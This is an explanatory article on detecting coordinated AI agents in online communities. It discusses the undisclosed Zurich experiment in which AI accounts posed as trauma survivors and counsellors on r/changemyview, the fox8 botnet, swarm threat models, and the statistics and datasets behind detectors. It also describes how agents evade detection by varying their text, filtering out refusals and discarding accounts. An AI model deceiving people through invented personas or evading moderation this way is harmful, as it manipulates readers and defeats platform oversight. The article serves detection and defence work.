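# Detecting coordinated AI agents in online communities from their posting histories

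## What coordinated AI agents are and why single posts do not reveal them

An AI agent on a social platform is an account whose posts and actions are produced by a language model with some autonomy. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and instructs it, and one operator can run a single agent or thousands. Coordinated agents work toward a shared aim, such as promoting a product, shifting opinion on a political question or coaxing secrets out of people. Researchers and platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" when accounts work together and mislead others about who they are or who controls them. They applied the term to human-run fake accounts and scripted bots before language models wrote any of the posts.

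Moderators often see such accounts one post at a time, in a complaint queue or a thread. Checking single posts worked reasonably well against bots that pasted the same text everywhere. But a language model can write a new post to suit each thread, so each post may be harmless or even useful while the posts together serve an aim that is not apparent from any one of them. To see that aim, a moderator needs posting histories, which list everything an account has posted and done in a community over a stated period, in chronological order.

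### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The team wanted to measure how well language models persuade people who do not know they are arguing with one. The moderators' post about the experiment, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists 13 accounts that were still active and mentions others that Reddit had already removed, but gives no total for accounts or comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive of comments that the moderators later released and puts the number of accounts at 34. The archive holds 1,532 comments from 33 of them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports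 1,783 comments, so the archive is probably incomplete.

The researchers tried three ways of writing replies. The first two used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, the models saw only the post. In the other, they also saw a profile of its author, whose gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning a separate model had guessed from their posting history. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had won "deltas", which posters on the forum award to comments that change their minds. For each post, the models wrote sixteen candidate replies, a judge model ranked them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. The researchers told the moderators that they had checked every comment for harmful content. The Decoder counted 137 deltas awarded to the accounts.

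No reader exposed any of this. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, as a disclosure step in the study that the university's review board had approved. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, waited for the answer and told the community on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval, although the principal investigator received a warning. According to the withdrawn draft of the study, quoted by Future Humanism, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Reddit's chief legal officer said in a statement that the company learned of the experiment only after it had run, as covered in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*.

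*AI bots broke Reddit rules in controversial persuasion test*, which relays 404 Media's reporting, reports that Reddit's automated system "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts as potential spam, hiding their posts without telling the account holder. That figure is consistent with the 13 surviving accounts on the moderators' list. The system caught most of the accounts, but nobody at Reddit knew they were AI agents.

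The comments revealed little when read one at a time. The moderators quote one in which a man describes being sexually abused at 15. Someone who reads only that comment cannot check it and, on a civil forum, has little inclination to try. Other accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found the patterns by coding the whole archive. Of the comments, 93.3% disagreed with or corrected the other person, 74.8% appealed to outside sources and 64.7% claimed direct personal experience. In 42.9%, the writer took on an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. Human counter-arguments from the same forum relied less on authority and were less adversarial.

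But these proportions are calculated over 1,532 comments and can't identify a single comment as an AI agent's, because plenty of people on a debate forum also disagree with the poster and cite a study. Jaidka and Ahmed also knew beforehand which comments came from the Zurich accounts, which a moderator would not know.

### Automated, coordinated, or hiding an agenda

People who suspect an account tend to confuse three questions: whether it is automated, whether it is coordinated with other accounts, and whether it has a hidden agenda, meaning that its posts serve an aim it conceals. Answering yes to one does not answer the others, as a few invented cases show.

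On a gardening forum, a language model runs an account that answers questions about seedlings with the local frost forecast. The account is automated, but it works alone and has no hidden aim.

Twelve residents agree in a group chat to oppose a library closure on their town's forum on Tuesday evening. They post under their own names, within an hour of each other, and several use the same sentence. They are people coordinating without hiding it, but a crude detector would very likely flag them.

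Suppose a hiker writes her own posts and gives sound advice about routes, but occasionally praises a make of boot without disclosing that the manufacturer pays her. She has a hidden agenda, but she uses no software and has no accomplice. If the manufacturer replaces her with forty rented AI agents, each with its own invented biography and favourite mountain, the accounts are automated and coordinated, and they also have a hidden agenda.

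The answer to all three questions is also yes for the Zurich accounts, though less clearly. Models wrote the comments but people reviewed them, so the accounts were only partly automated. One team ran all the accounts for one purpose, but they rarely commented in the same thread. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread across 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads contain more than one of them. A search for accounts that repeatedly appear in the same discussions would have found almost nothing. Each comment argued openly for a position, but the accounts concealed their agenda, which was to experiment on the people reading the comments.

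Whether a moderator has to show automation, common control or a hidden agenda depends on the rule being enforced. r/changemyview forbids undisclosed AI content, so showing undisclosed automation is enough there. A platform that forbids fake networks has to show that the accounts are under common control, whether people or AI write the posts. A hidden agenda is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because it concerns intent and the posts that serve it may be true.

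### Swarms and the botnets before them

The most demanding version of the threat has a definition from an article in *Science*. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and a memory.
2. They coordinate toward shared objectives while they vary their tone and content.
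3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on more than one platform.

Older botnets relied on repetition. Their operators scheduled posts by hand or ran rigid scripts, and messages rose in the rankings because they were posted so often. Repetition also made the accounts easy to find, since detectors of coordinated behaviour generally search for activity so similar across accounts that independent users are unlikely to have produced it. Agents that write in different voices and post at different rhythms remove much of that similarity. They also remove the limit that human labour places on an operation. Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which depended on human staff. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content,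 and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

The Zurich accounts were not a swarm by this definition. They varied their content enough, but people checked their comments, and the accounts posted only on Reddit.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) recasts the properties as matters of degree and defines four levels. At the first, people use models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, several accounts keep up distinct personas and spread aligned content, but people still direct most of what they do. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, they also revise their own intermediate goals. A large volume of AI-written political posts does not make a swarm, and neither does a set of fake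 accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule.

The same paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The documented cases are less autonomous. They include the fox8 botnet, whose accounts posted ChatGPT-generated text on Twitter.

X, formerly Twitter, made a much larger claim in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, the company announced "a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts", which it described as suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts. It said that 200 of them had posted in a way that could manipulate the American debate on AI and energy, for instance by arguing that data centres push up household electricity bills. X suspended the accounts that broke its authenticity policy. It did not say who ran the accounts, how many people they reached or what the other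 199,800 were posting.

Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that the cartoons in X's sample posts also appear in a June 2026 OpenAI report about ChatGPT users, probably in China, who had requested material against data centres. Those users had also posted genuine news stories about electricity auctions and power demand, and a moderator who read one would have had no reason to remove it. People typed the requests, which suggests the first or second level of the ladder. X published examples but no list of accounts, so outsiders cannot check the figure of 200,000 accounts. For nearly all of them, outsiders also cannot distinguish between automation, coordination and a hidden agenda.

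It is unclear how reassuring the lack of recorded swarms is. Detectors rely heavily on similarity, which a swarm that fits the definition would avoid, so a working swarm could go unrecorded. But this reasoning could excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely, so it should carry little weight. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and established accounts while models produce posts in volume, translate and maintain personas. These operations would complicate detection because some of the posts would come from real people with real histories.

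### Evidence along a history and across accounts

Evidence too weak to detect in one post can add up over an account's history. Suppose that on the hiking forum one in ten posts by ordinary members praises a brand, against one in five by paid accounts. A single post with praise then only doubles the odds that the account is paid, which is too little to act on. If an account has a hundred posts and twenty contain praise, each of the twenty multiplies the odds by 2 and each of the other eighty multiplies them by 0.8/0.9. Together they multiply the odds by 2²⁰ × (0.8/0.9)⁸⁰, or about 85. This calculation treats the posts as independent, which is not quite true. An honest member who loves her boots will praise them repeatedly, so 85 is an overestimate.

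Evidence can also build up from coincidences between accounts. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a one in a hundred chance of replying in the same thread within the same minute on any given day. The chance of this happening three days in a row is one in a million, but a forum with 10,000 accounts contains almost 50 million pairs, so about 50 pairs would show the pattern by luck. Investigators therefore need a null model, a calculation of how much similarity independent accounts would show by chance, before they can call any similarity suspicious.

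An operator can limit either kind of evidence. Accounts that the operator discards after five posts have too little history to analyze, and a lone account has no related accounts to compare it with. Limiting both is harder while reaching many people, because a few lasting accounts build up long histories, and many short-lived ones have to share a purpose that comparison can reveal.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, gave researchers an unusual place to test such methods. It is a Reddit-like network where AI agents do the posting, in communities called submolts. Automation is the stated norm there, so the question becomes how much of an agent's behavior comes from the person behind it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes one account that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, with a median gap of 2.2 seconds. A person could not type comments that fast, but the pace does not show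 who set the account running or why. The paper also attributes four other accounts to one human controller, largely because of their timing, even though their comments were more varied than the average account's. Methods that work on Moltbook may do worse on networks for humans, where agents have a reason to pass as people.

### How to measure a detector

Claims about detectors rest on a handful of measures, all but one of which are calculated from a table of four counts. As an example, a community might have 1,000 accounts, 20 of them guilty. "Guilty" here means that the answer to the detector's question, whichever of the three it addresses, is yes. A good score for detecting automation is not evidence that a detector can identify agendas.

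| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are guilty, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of guilty accounts that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are guilty, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three out of four flagged accounts therefore belong to innocent people, even though 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate seem good.

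Precision is only 25% because the base rate is low. With the same recall and false-positive rate in a test set of 500 guilty and 500 innocent accounts, the detector would flag 400 of the guilty and 25 of the innocent, for a precision of 94%. Researchers often test on balanced sets like this, so a moderator who sees a reported precision of 94% and uses the detector in a real community will get a precision of 25%.

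F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.38 in the table and 0.86 in the balanced set, so it also changes with the base rate. Plain accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector classifies correctly, is misleading here because a detector that never flags anybody reaches 98%, while the one in the table reaches 94.7%.

Computing AUC requires a score for each account, not just a flag. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random coordinated account a higher score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The community in the table has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and AUC is the share that the detector ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across studies. For the same reason, a detector can have a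 high AUC and still have the low precision shown above.

If the second-hand figure for r/changemyview is right, Reddit's spam filter caught 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, a recall of 62%. That is a respectable result for a filter that wasn't targeted at them. Its false-positive rate and precision depend on how many ordinary members it also hid over those four months, and counting them would require a list of accounts whose true status is known.

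## Collecting posting histories and labelled examples

To build or test a detector, researchers need posting histories and accounts whose true status they know. Both are hard to get. How researchers collect them also creates patterns in the data, and a detector can learn those patterns but very little about AI agents.

### What goes into a history

Moderators usually start by collecting posts from their own community, where they know the habits and can see the posts they removed. But these posts don't show what an account does elsewhere. An agent that recommends one brand of boot on a hiking forum may also recommend it to runners and dog owners on other forums, and the moderators of each forum would see only a helpful member with a preference. Collecting the account's posts from every community solves that problem but can make the pattern harder to notice. If the account also writes hundreds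 of comments about football, boot recommendations become a small share of its posts.

Researchers often collect a fixed number of recent posts from each account, but the period these cover depends on how often the account posts. *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021), a widely used dataset of Twitter accounts, kept the latest 200 tweets from each one. Two hundred posts cover more than eight years for somebody who posts twice a month, but only about a quarter of an hour for the Moltbook account that posted 8,337 comments in ten hours. A window of recent posts can also hide a change of owner, as when an account discusses cooking for years, falls silent and comes back as a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

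A history that contains only posts omits votes, likes and follows, which accounts can also use to promote an agenda. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, cite earlier work on accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked posts to manipulate a platform's ranking. The dataset should include the post each reply answers, because praise for a boot is less suspicious when somebody has just asked which boots to buy.

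Deleted posts are often the most interesting ones. Operators delete mistakes and moderators remove spam, so a history collected late looks cleaner than the account was. Whole accounts also disappear. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) sampled 4,000 accounts that had tweeted between 8 and 14 May 2023 and could no longer reach 130 of them on 17 May.

Most studies also set a minimum number of posts per account. Pote and colleagues dropped accounts with fewer than ten tweets. A minimum removes accounts with too few posts to judge fairly, but it also removes throwaway accounts. It should be higher when accounts rarely reveal their agenda. In the fox8 botnet, which Yang and Menczer describe, about 3% of an average account's tweets linked to the websites the botnet promoted. If each tweet independently had a 3% chance of containing such a link, ten tweets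 would contain none 74% of the time, and a hundred tweets would contain none 5% of the time.

### What platforms can see

A platform has the best evidence that several accounts are under common control. It can see which devices and network addresses log in to which accounts, how each account votes and what its holder deleted. This evidence can still mislead, because people in a family or an office can share a device.

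Outsiders could once see the name of the app that posted each tweet, though X has since removed that field. Pote and colleagues used it to study 43 influence operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They found 48 apps whose names all began with "erased" followed by digits, which 1,453 accounts used to post in about a dozen campaigns, from Serbia to Venezuela. The most likely explanation is a service that rented out posting software to different clients, but the apps are gone and the researchers could not confirm it. Adding app use to a coordination detector improved it modestly but consistently.

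An account's history can include actions its owner didn't choose. In the same study, the researchers opened a test account and authorised a web game called RoundYearFun to use it. The app then followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without notifying the researchers. An innocent player's history would therefore show signs of coordinated promotion.

### What model providers can see

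Companies that sell access to language models can see the instructions used to generate posts. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces an example from OpenAI's threat report of February 2026, in which six X accounts posted six comments that matched a batch generated by a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI could trace all six comments to one customer, although to readers on X they would have looked like the opinions of six people.

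The operation against data centres in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) left evidence besides its posts. Its operators used ChatGPT accounts to request code for automating logins and managing interactions on several platforms, and help with work reports that discussed operational security. Ordinary commenters don't need such reports, so these requests are stronger evidence of organisation than any of the posts could be.

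Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that used Claude, the company's model, both to write content and to decide when its accounts would comment, like or re-share, based on each account's political persona. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the operation ran 100 personas on Facebook and X, which engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. The operation favoured long-lived accounts and moderate views over posts that might go viral. Claude orchestrated the accounts, and this shared control would be evidence of coordination even if no two accounts had ever posted similar text.

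But a provider sees drafts, and has to search the platforms to learn whether anyone posted them. It also can't follow an operator who switches to another provider's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credits Anthropic's published details for the connection. Operators who run an open model on their own computers leave no prompts with either company.

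Shared content is weaker evidence than shared prompts. In another case, OpenAI noticed that an X account in one operation had posted images that accounts in a second operation had already shared. It judged that this was not enough to establish a connection, since anyone can copy an image.

### What outside researchers can see

Outside researchers can collect far fewer public posts than they could before 2023. Twitter used to give academics free access to its API, the interface programs use to read and write posts. X ended free academic access, and Pote and colleagues describe the paid access as extremely expensive. Filippo Menczer, a co-author of the fox8 study, wrote in Salon in 2026 that researchers no longer have the platform data they need to monitor this kind of manipulation.

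Reddit began charging for large-scale use of its API in 2023, and many researchers rely on old archives instead. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit conversations from a collection that ends in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For public data, they apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12) (Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*). For internal data, they apply through a national regulator under Article 40(4). Applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests (European Commission, *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*).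 The detailed rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). X is among the platforms that the rules cover (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, *Time To Deliver*, 2025).

Vetted researchers can now, in principle, request some of the signals that only platforms hold, but the process is slow and limited to research on systemic risks in the EU. A volunteer who wants to check a suspicious account on a hiking forum would not qualify. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this research.

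### Takedown archives

Training or testing a detector requires account labels as well as posting histories. For coordination, the best labels have come from platforms. Twitter published archives of accounts it had suspended for suspected involvement in influence operations, including every tweet since each account opened. It could draw on evidence that outsiders didn't have. According to Pote and colleagues, the company no longer provides the archives.

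These archives contain only the operations that Twitter caught, so a detector trained on them learns to find the kinds of operations Twitter could already find. The labels identify inauthentic coordination, but not whether software or a person wrote a given tweet. The operations that Pote and colleagues studied all ended before ChatGPT existed.

An archive of accounts from information operations also lacks ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) supplies these controls for 26 campaigns. Earlier control sets typically took accounts that had posted on the same topics as the operation, but included only their posts on those topics. The operation's accounts came with their full histories, so a detector could separate the two groups by the range of topics in their posts. The newer set includes the controls' posts on other topics.

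The share of operation accounts in these datasets is still an arbitrary result of how the data were collected. In the version that Pote and colleagues used, one Russian campaign has 20 operation accounts and 25,550 controls, while a campaign from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates has 224 and 242. A detector with the same recall and false-positive rate on both would have much lower precision on the Russian campaign.

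### The fox8 botnet

The best-known labels for accounts that run on language models come from operators' carelessness. ChatGPT often refused improper requests with a stock sentence that began by identifying it as an AI language model, and programs that posted every reply unchecked posted these refusals too. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

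The researchers checked a sample of 100 of those accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Among the rest, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. The same owner had registered all three within two days of each other in February 2023. The sites shared an IP address, carried articles copied from established publishers and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of the sites, and the researchers grouped these as the "fox8" botnet.

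Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old. They mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Their recent tweets included 1,205 refusals or similar slips, roughly one per account. About 81% of these came from requests for harmful or hateful content, and another 12% from requests the model could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. The accounts were less convincing as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with much less variation than among ordinary users, and any two were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group of users interested in AI.

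Existing detectors failed on them. Botometer, a tool that rates Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features, detected almost none of them at a threshold of 2.5. Its makers had trained it on cruder bots, before ChatGPT. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave even the tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself a near-zero probability of being AI-written.

OpenAI's text classifier did better, at least on test data. It gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the accounts' other tweets ranged across the whole scale. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores for each account and chose the threshold that best separated the botnet from an equal number of human accounts, which gave an F1 of 0.84. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious.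 Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen".

Yang and Menczer found fox8 by searching for accounts that had posted a language model's refusal by mistake, so every account in the network had done this at least once. That limits what anyone can learn from it. A competent operator would filter out such replies with a few lines of code or use an open model that does not refuse. An operator who asks only for friendly advice about boots may never trigger a refusal. In Salon, Menczer calls fox8 "only the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but we can't estimate from one carelessly run network how many others there are.

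A second problem with Fox8-23, the dataset built from the case, is that its two halves differ in period and subject. The 1,140 human accounts come from four older collections, whose tweets date from years before ChatGPT. This kept AI-written text out of the human half, but it also means a detector could score well by recognising cryptocurrency talk from 2023.

### Annotators, spam flags and synthetic personas

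When no platform or operator has disclosed which accounts are bots, researchers ask people to label them. For TwiBot-20, five annotators examined each account, and four had to agree for a label to count. Such agreement is hard to get. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) describes a dataset labelled by 300 annotators who had passed a test on accounts with known answers, averaging 94% accuracy. Their agreement with one another was only 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test accounts may have been easier to judge than the rest, which would explain the gap.

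Human annotators also have consistent biases. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that annotators tend to label accounts they disagree with as bots. On a political forum, that would put dissenters among the accounts labelled as bots.

Spam flags are easier to collect because the platform has already issued them. They are weak labels, meaning indirect signs used in place of confirmed findings. Reddit's filter missed 13 of the Zurich accounts, so a dataset built from its flags would include them as negative examples and train a detector to ignore them. It would also include ordinary advertisers as positive examples, which may be fine for a study of spam but not for one of hidden agendas. MoltGraph, a dataset of activity on Moltbook, also relies on spam-based labels.

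Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by creating the accounts to be detected themselves, as in the synthetic MOLT-INTENT data. Trokhymovych and colleagues had models imitate real users of Reddit and Telegram. For each user, one model wrote a profile from up to ten past conversations. A second model used the profile and a thread the user had joined to write a reply in the user's place. In half the runs, it also received the user's five past threads most similar to that one. The researchers matched the length of the original reply and replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which are often signs of model-written text, unless the user also wrote that way. They produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages.

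Labels of this kind identify the imitations with certainty, but the imitations are modelled on operators the researchers imagined. The team's best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on single posts from its own test data, but only 0.71 on Fox8-23, where a sister model reached 0.72. The best existing text detector in the comparison reached 0.62. Some simulations contain no people. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) uses one with 1,000 agents, so the researchers had to add 1,000 human accounts from elsewhere. A detector trained on such data could learn to tell a simulation from a real network instead of agents from people.

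### Why simple rules score well on bot datasets

Hays and colleagues showed how much such accidents matter by training simple decision trees on eleven standard datasets of Twitter bots, on which published detectors often scored close to perfect. Each tree used at most four yes-or-no questions about an account, but on most of the datasets the trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy.

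On a dataset called cresci-2017, a single question, such as whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", was enough for 98% accuracy in telling bots from humans. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had found them because they used that word. On another dataset, caverlee-2011, the date an account opened accounted for much of the accuracy, probably because the researchers had gathered newly opened spam accounts over a few months.

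On TwiBot-20, a rule that checked only whether Twitter had verified the account was 82% accurate, about five points below the best detector. Feng and colleagues had begun their search from well-known users, many of them verified, and had labelled every verified account as human, so the rule partly reproduced their labelling procedure.

A simple rule could also succeed because bots are simple. In that case, a detector trained on some datasets should work on another. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests, which are larger models, on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

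| Dataset | Most questions asked per account | Simple rule, same dataset | Larger model, trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The larger models did little better than guessing on three of these four datasets. They did better on cresci-2017, but it shares accounts and collection methods with some of the other datasets. The larger models used only a few features, such as counts of followers and tweets, so models with richer features might transfer somewhat better.

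Newer datasets have not clearly fixed the fault. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) is far larger, with a million accounts. Experts labelled 1,000 of them, and the remaining labels came from combining eight hand-written rules with seven detectors trained on most of the expert labels. The rules again use verified status as a signal. The final labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of the accounts held back for testing. But only 14% of the accounts in the dataset are labelled "bot", so if the test accounts had a similar mix, labelling every account human would have matched the experts on about 86%.

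Both TwiBot datasets are still used as main benchmarks, for example in *CSC* (2026), although their accounts predate ChatGPT. On datasets made for language-model bots, scores are near-perfect again. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy on Fox8-23 and on BotSim-24, a simulated set. High scores alone do not prove that a dataset is faulty, but there is good reason to suspect Fox8-23 because its human accounts come from a different period than its bots.

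A result in Katyal (2026), *Account-history features for social bot detection*, has the same weakness. His detector used only account details such as age and follower counts, with no post text, and reached an AUC of 0.977 on 2,432 Twitter accounts. He concludes that such features should be the main signal because a language model cannot rewrite them. But 46% of the human accounts in his data had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and the bot accounts were on average almost three years newer. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, so a detector that treats age as a sign of a human account would have tended to miss them.

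## Scoring each post and combining the scores across a history

Detectors that use what an account writes, rather than its age or follower count, usually work in two steps. First, a classifier gives each post a numerical score. Then a rule combines these per-post scores into one judgement about the account, a step called aggregation. Even a weak classifier can make a good detector this way if the account has posted enough and the classifier's errors on its posts aren't all in the same direction.

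### What a per-post score can measure

Most published scores estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote the post. Some methods need no training examples. GLTR counts how many of a text's words were among a language model's top predictions, because generated text tends to use likely words. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. GECScore has a model correct the text's grammar and measures how much changes, since people usually make more mistakes than language models do.

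Other detectors learn from labelled text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained one called OSM-Det on human writing and the output of 12 language models. It classified 97.9% of their test texts correctly. OSM-Det is also the existing detector that did far worse on the fox8 botnet's tweets, with an AUC of only 0.62 in the tests by Trokhymovych and colleagues.

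A promotion score gives the probability that a post recommends a product, a service or a website. A stance score measures how strongly a post supports or opposes something the investigator has named in advance, such as a new bypass. Community fit describes how typical a post is of its forum. An investigator can measure it by training a small model on the forum's past posts and checking how well the model predicts the words of the new one. Poor fit is an imperfect sign of an agent, because newcomers also fit badly and an agent whose model is given the thread can imitate the forum's tone.

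Machine authorship is evidence of automation, while promotion and stance are evidence about an agenda. However, many people sincerely recommend things and hold the same opinion for years. None of these scores can establish coordination from a single account.

### Adding the evidence from independent posts

To combine scores properly, an investigator first converts each one into a likelihood ratio, which is the share of agents' posts that get such a score divided by the share of ordinary posts that do. If 6% of agents' posts and 1% of ordinary posts score above 0.9, a score above 0.9 has a ratio of 6.

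A classifier's probability also reflects the mix of examples in its training data, so it is not itself such a ratio. If half of those examples came from agents, a probability of 0.9 from a well-calibrated classifier corresponds to a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If only one in ten came from an agent, the same probability corresponds to a ratio of 81, because the odds rose from 1:9 to 9:1.

By Bayes' rule, a post multiplies the odds that the account is an agent by its likelihood ratio. If the posts are independent, the next post multiplies the odds again by its own ratio, and so on through the history. "Independent" here means that once we know which kind of account it is, the score of one post tells us nothing more about the score of another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

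log(odds after) = log(odds before) + Σ log [P(sᵢ | agent) / P(sᵢ | ordinary)]

where sᵢ is the score of post i. The earlier calculation about praise for boots was the same rule without the logarithms. When the ratios are right and the posts really are independent, no other rule catches more agents at the same false-positive rate. Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Suppose a detector flags 30% of an agent's posts (its recall) and 10% of an ordinary user's (its false-positive rate). A moderator can't rely on its result for a single post. A flag triples the odds that the account is an agent, which adds 1.10 to the natural log of the odds. A post without a flag multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which subtracts 0.25.

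With 50 posts, nine flagged posts multiply the odds that an account is an agent by 0.66, and ten multiply them by 2.5, so the natural rule is to flag accounts with ten or more. An agent averages 15 flagged posts in 50 and an ordinary user averages five. The detector is poor on single posts, but this rule works well on accounts because, under the binomial distribution, an agent has at least ten flagged posts 96% of the time and an ordinary user 2.5% of the time.

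### When an account's posts resemble one another

Those figures are valid only if the posts are independent, and one person's posts are not. Someone who writes short, formal sentences does so all year, so a detector that mistakes one of their posts for machine text will probably make the same mistake with later posts. A writer's level of English is another lasting trait. *Who Writes What* (2025) tested ten detectors on texts by writers at different levels, and the results of all ten differed significantly between levels. The detectors also ranked the levels in different orders, so a correction that works for one detector may make another less accurate.

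Dependence between posts can be expressed as a correlation, ρ. Take an ordinary user's posts, of which the detector flags 10%. If ρ is 0.1, then after one flagged post the chance of a flag on another post by the same user is 19%. This looks like a small effect, but it applies to every pair of posts in the history. When all pairs have the same correlation, the average of n scores is only as reliable as the average of

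n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 50 posts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 50/5.9, or about 8.5. More posts hardly help. Five hundred are worth 9.8, and no history, however long, is worth more than ten.

The table shows how the same detector performs on histories of different lengths. In the correlated case, each account has its own flag rate, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of 10% or 30% and enough spread to give a correlation of 0.1.

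| Posts | Flags needed | Recall, independent | False-positive rate, independent | Recall, correlation 0.1 | False-positive rate, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 4 | 89% | 13% | 73% | 21% |
| 50 | 10 | 96% | 2.5% | 73% | 17% |
| 100 | 19 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 75% | 17% |

Doubling the history from 50 to 100 posts nearly eliminates the errors if the posts are independent, but changes almost nothing if they have a correlation of 0.1. To restore the 2.5% false-positive rate with 50 correlated posts, a moderator would have to require 19 flags, which would reduce recall to 31%.

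Summing the evidence as if posts were independent also greatly overstates its strength. Under that assumption, 15 flags in an account's 50 posts multiply the odds by about 2,200. A crude correction is to scale the sum of logarithms by 8.5/50, because the 50 posts carry only as much information as 8.5 independent ones. This reduces the multiplier to about 3.7.

It is safer to measure an account's error rate directly than to calculate it from the error rate of single posts. An investigator can score the full histories of many accounts known to be ordinary, count the flags each one collects, and set the threshold from those counts so that it reflects ordinary users' habits. Picking posts from different threads and months also helps, because ten replies in one argument share a topic and a mood. Neither step removes the effect of a trait that runs through everything a person writes.

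### From messages to accounts on Fox8-23

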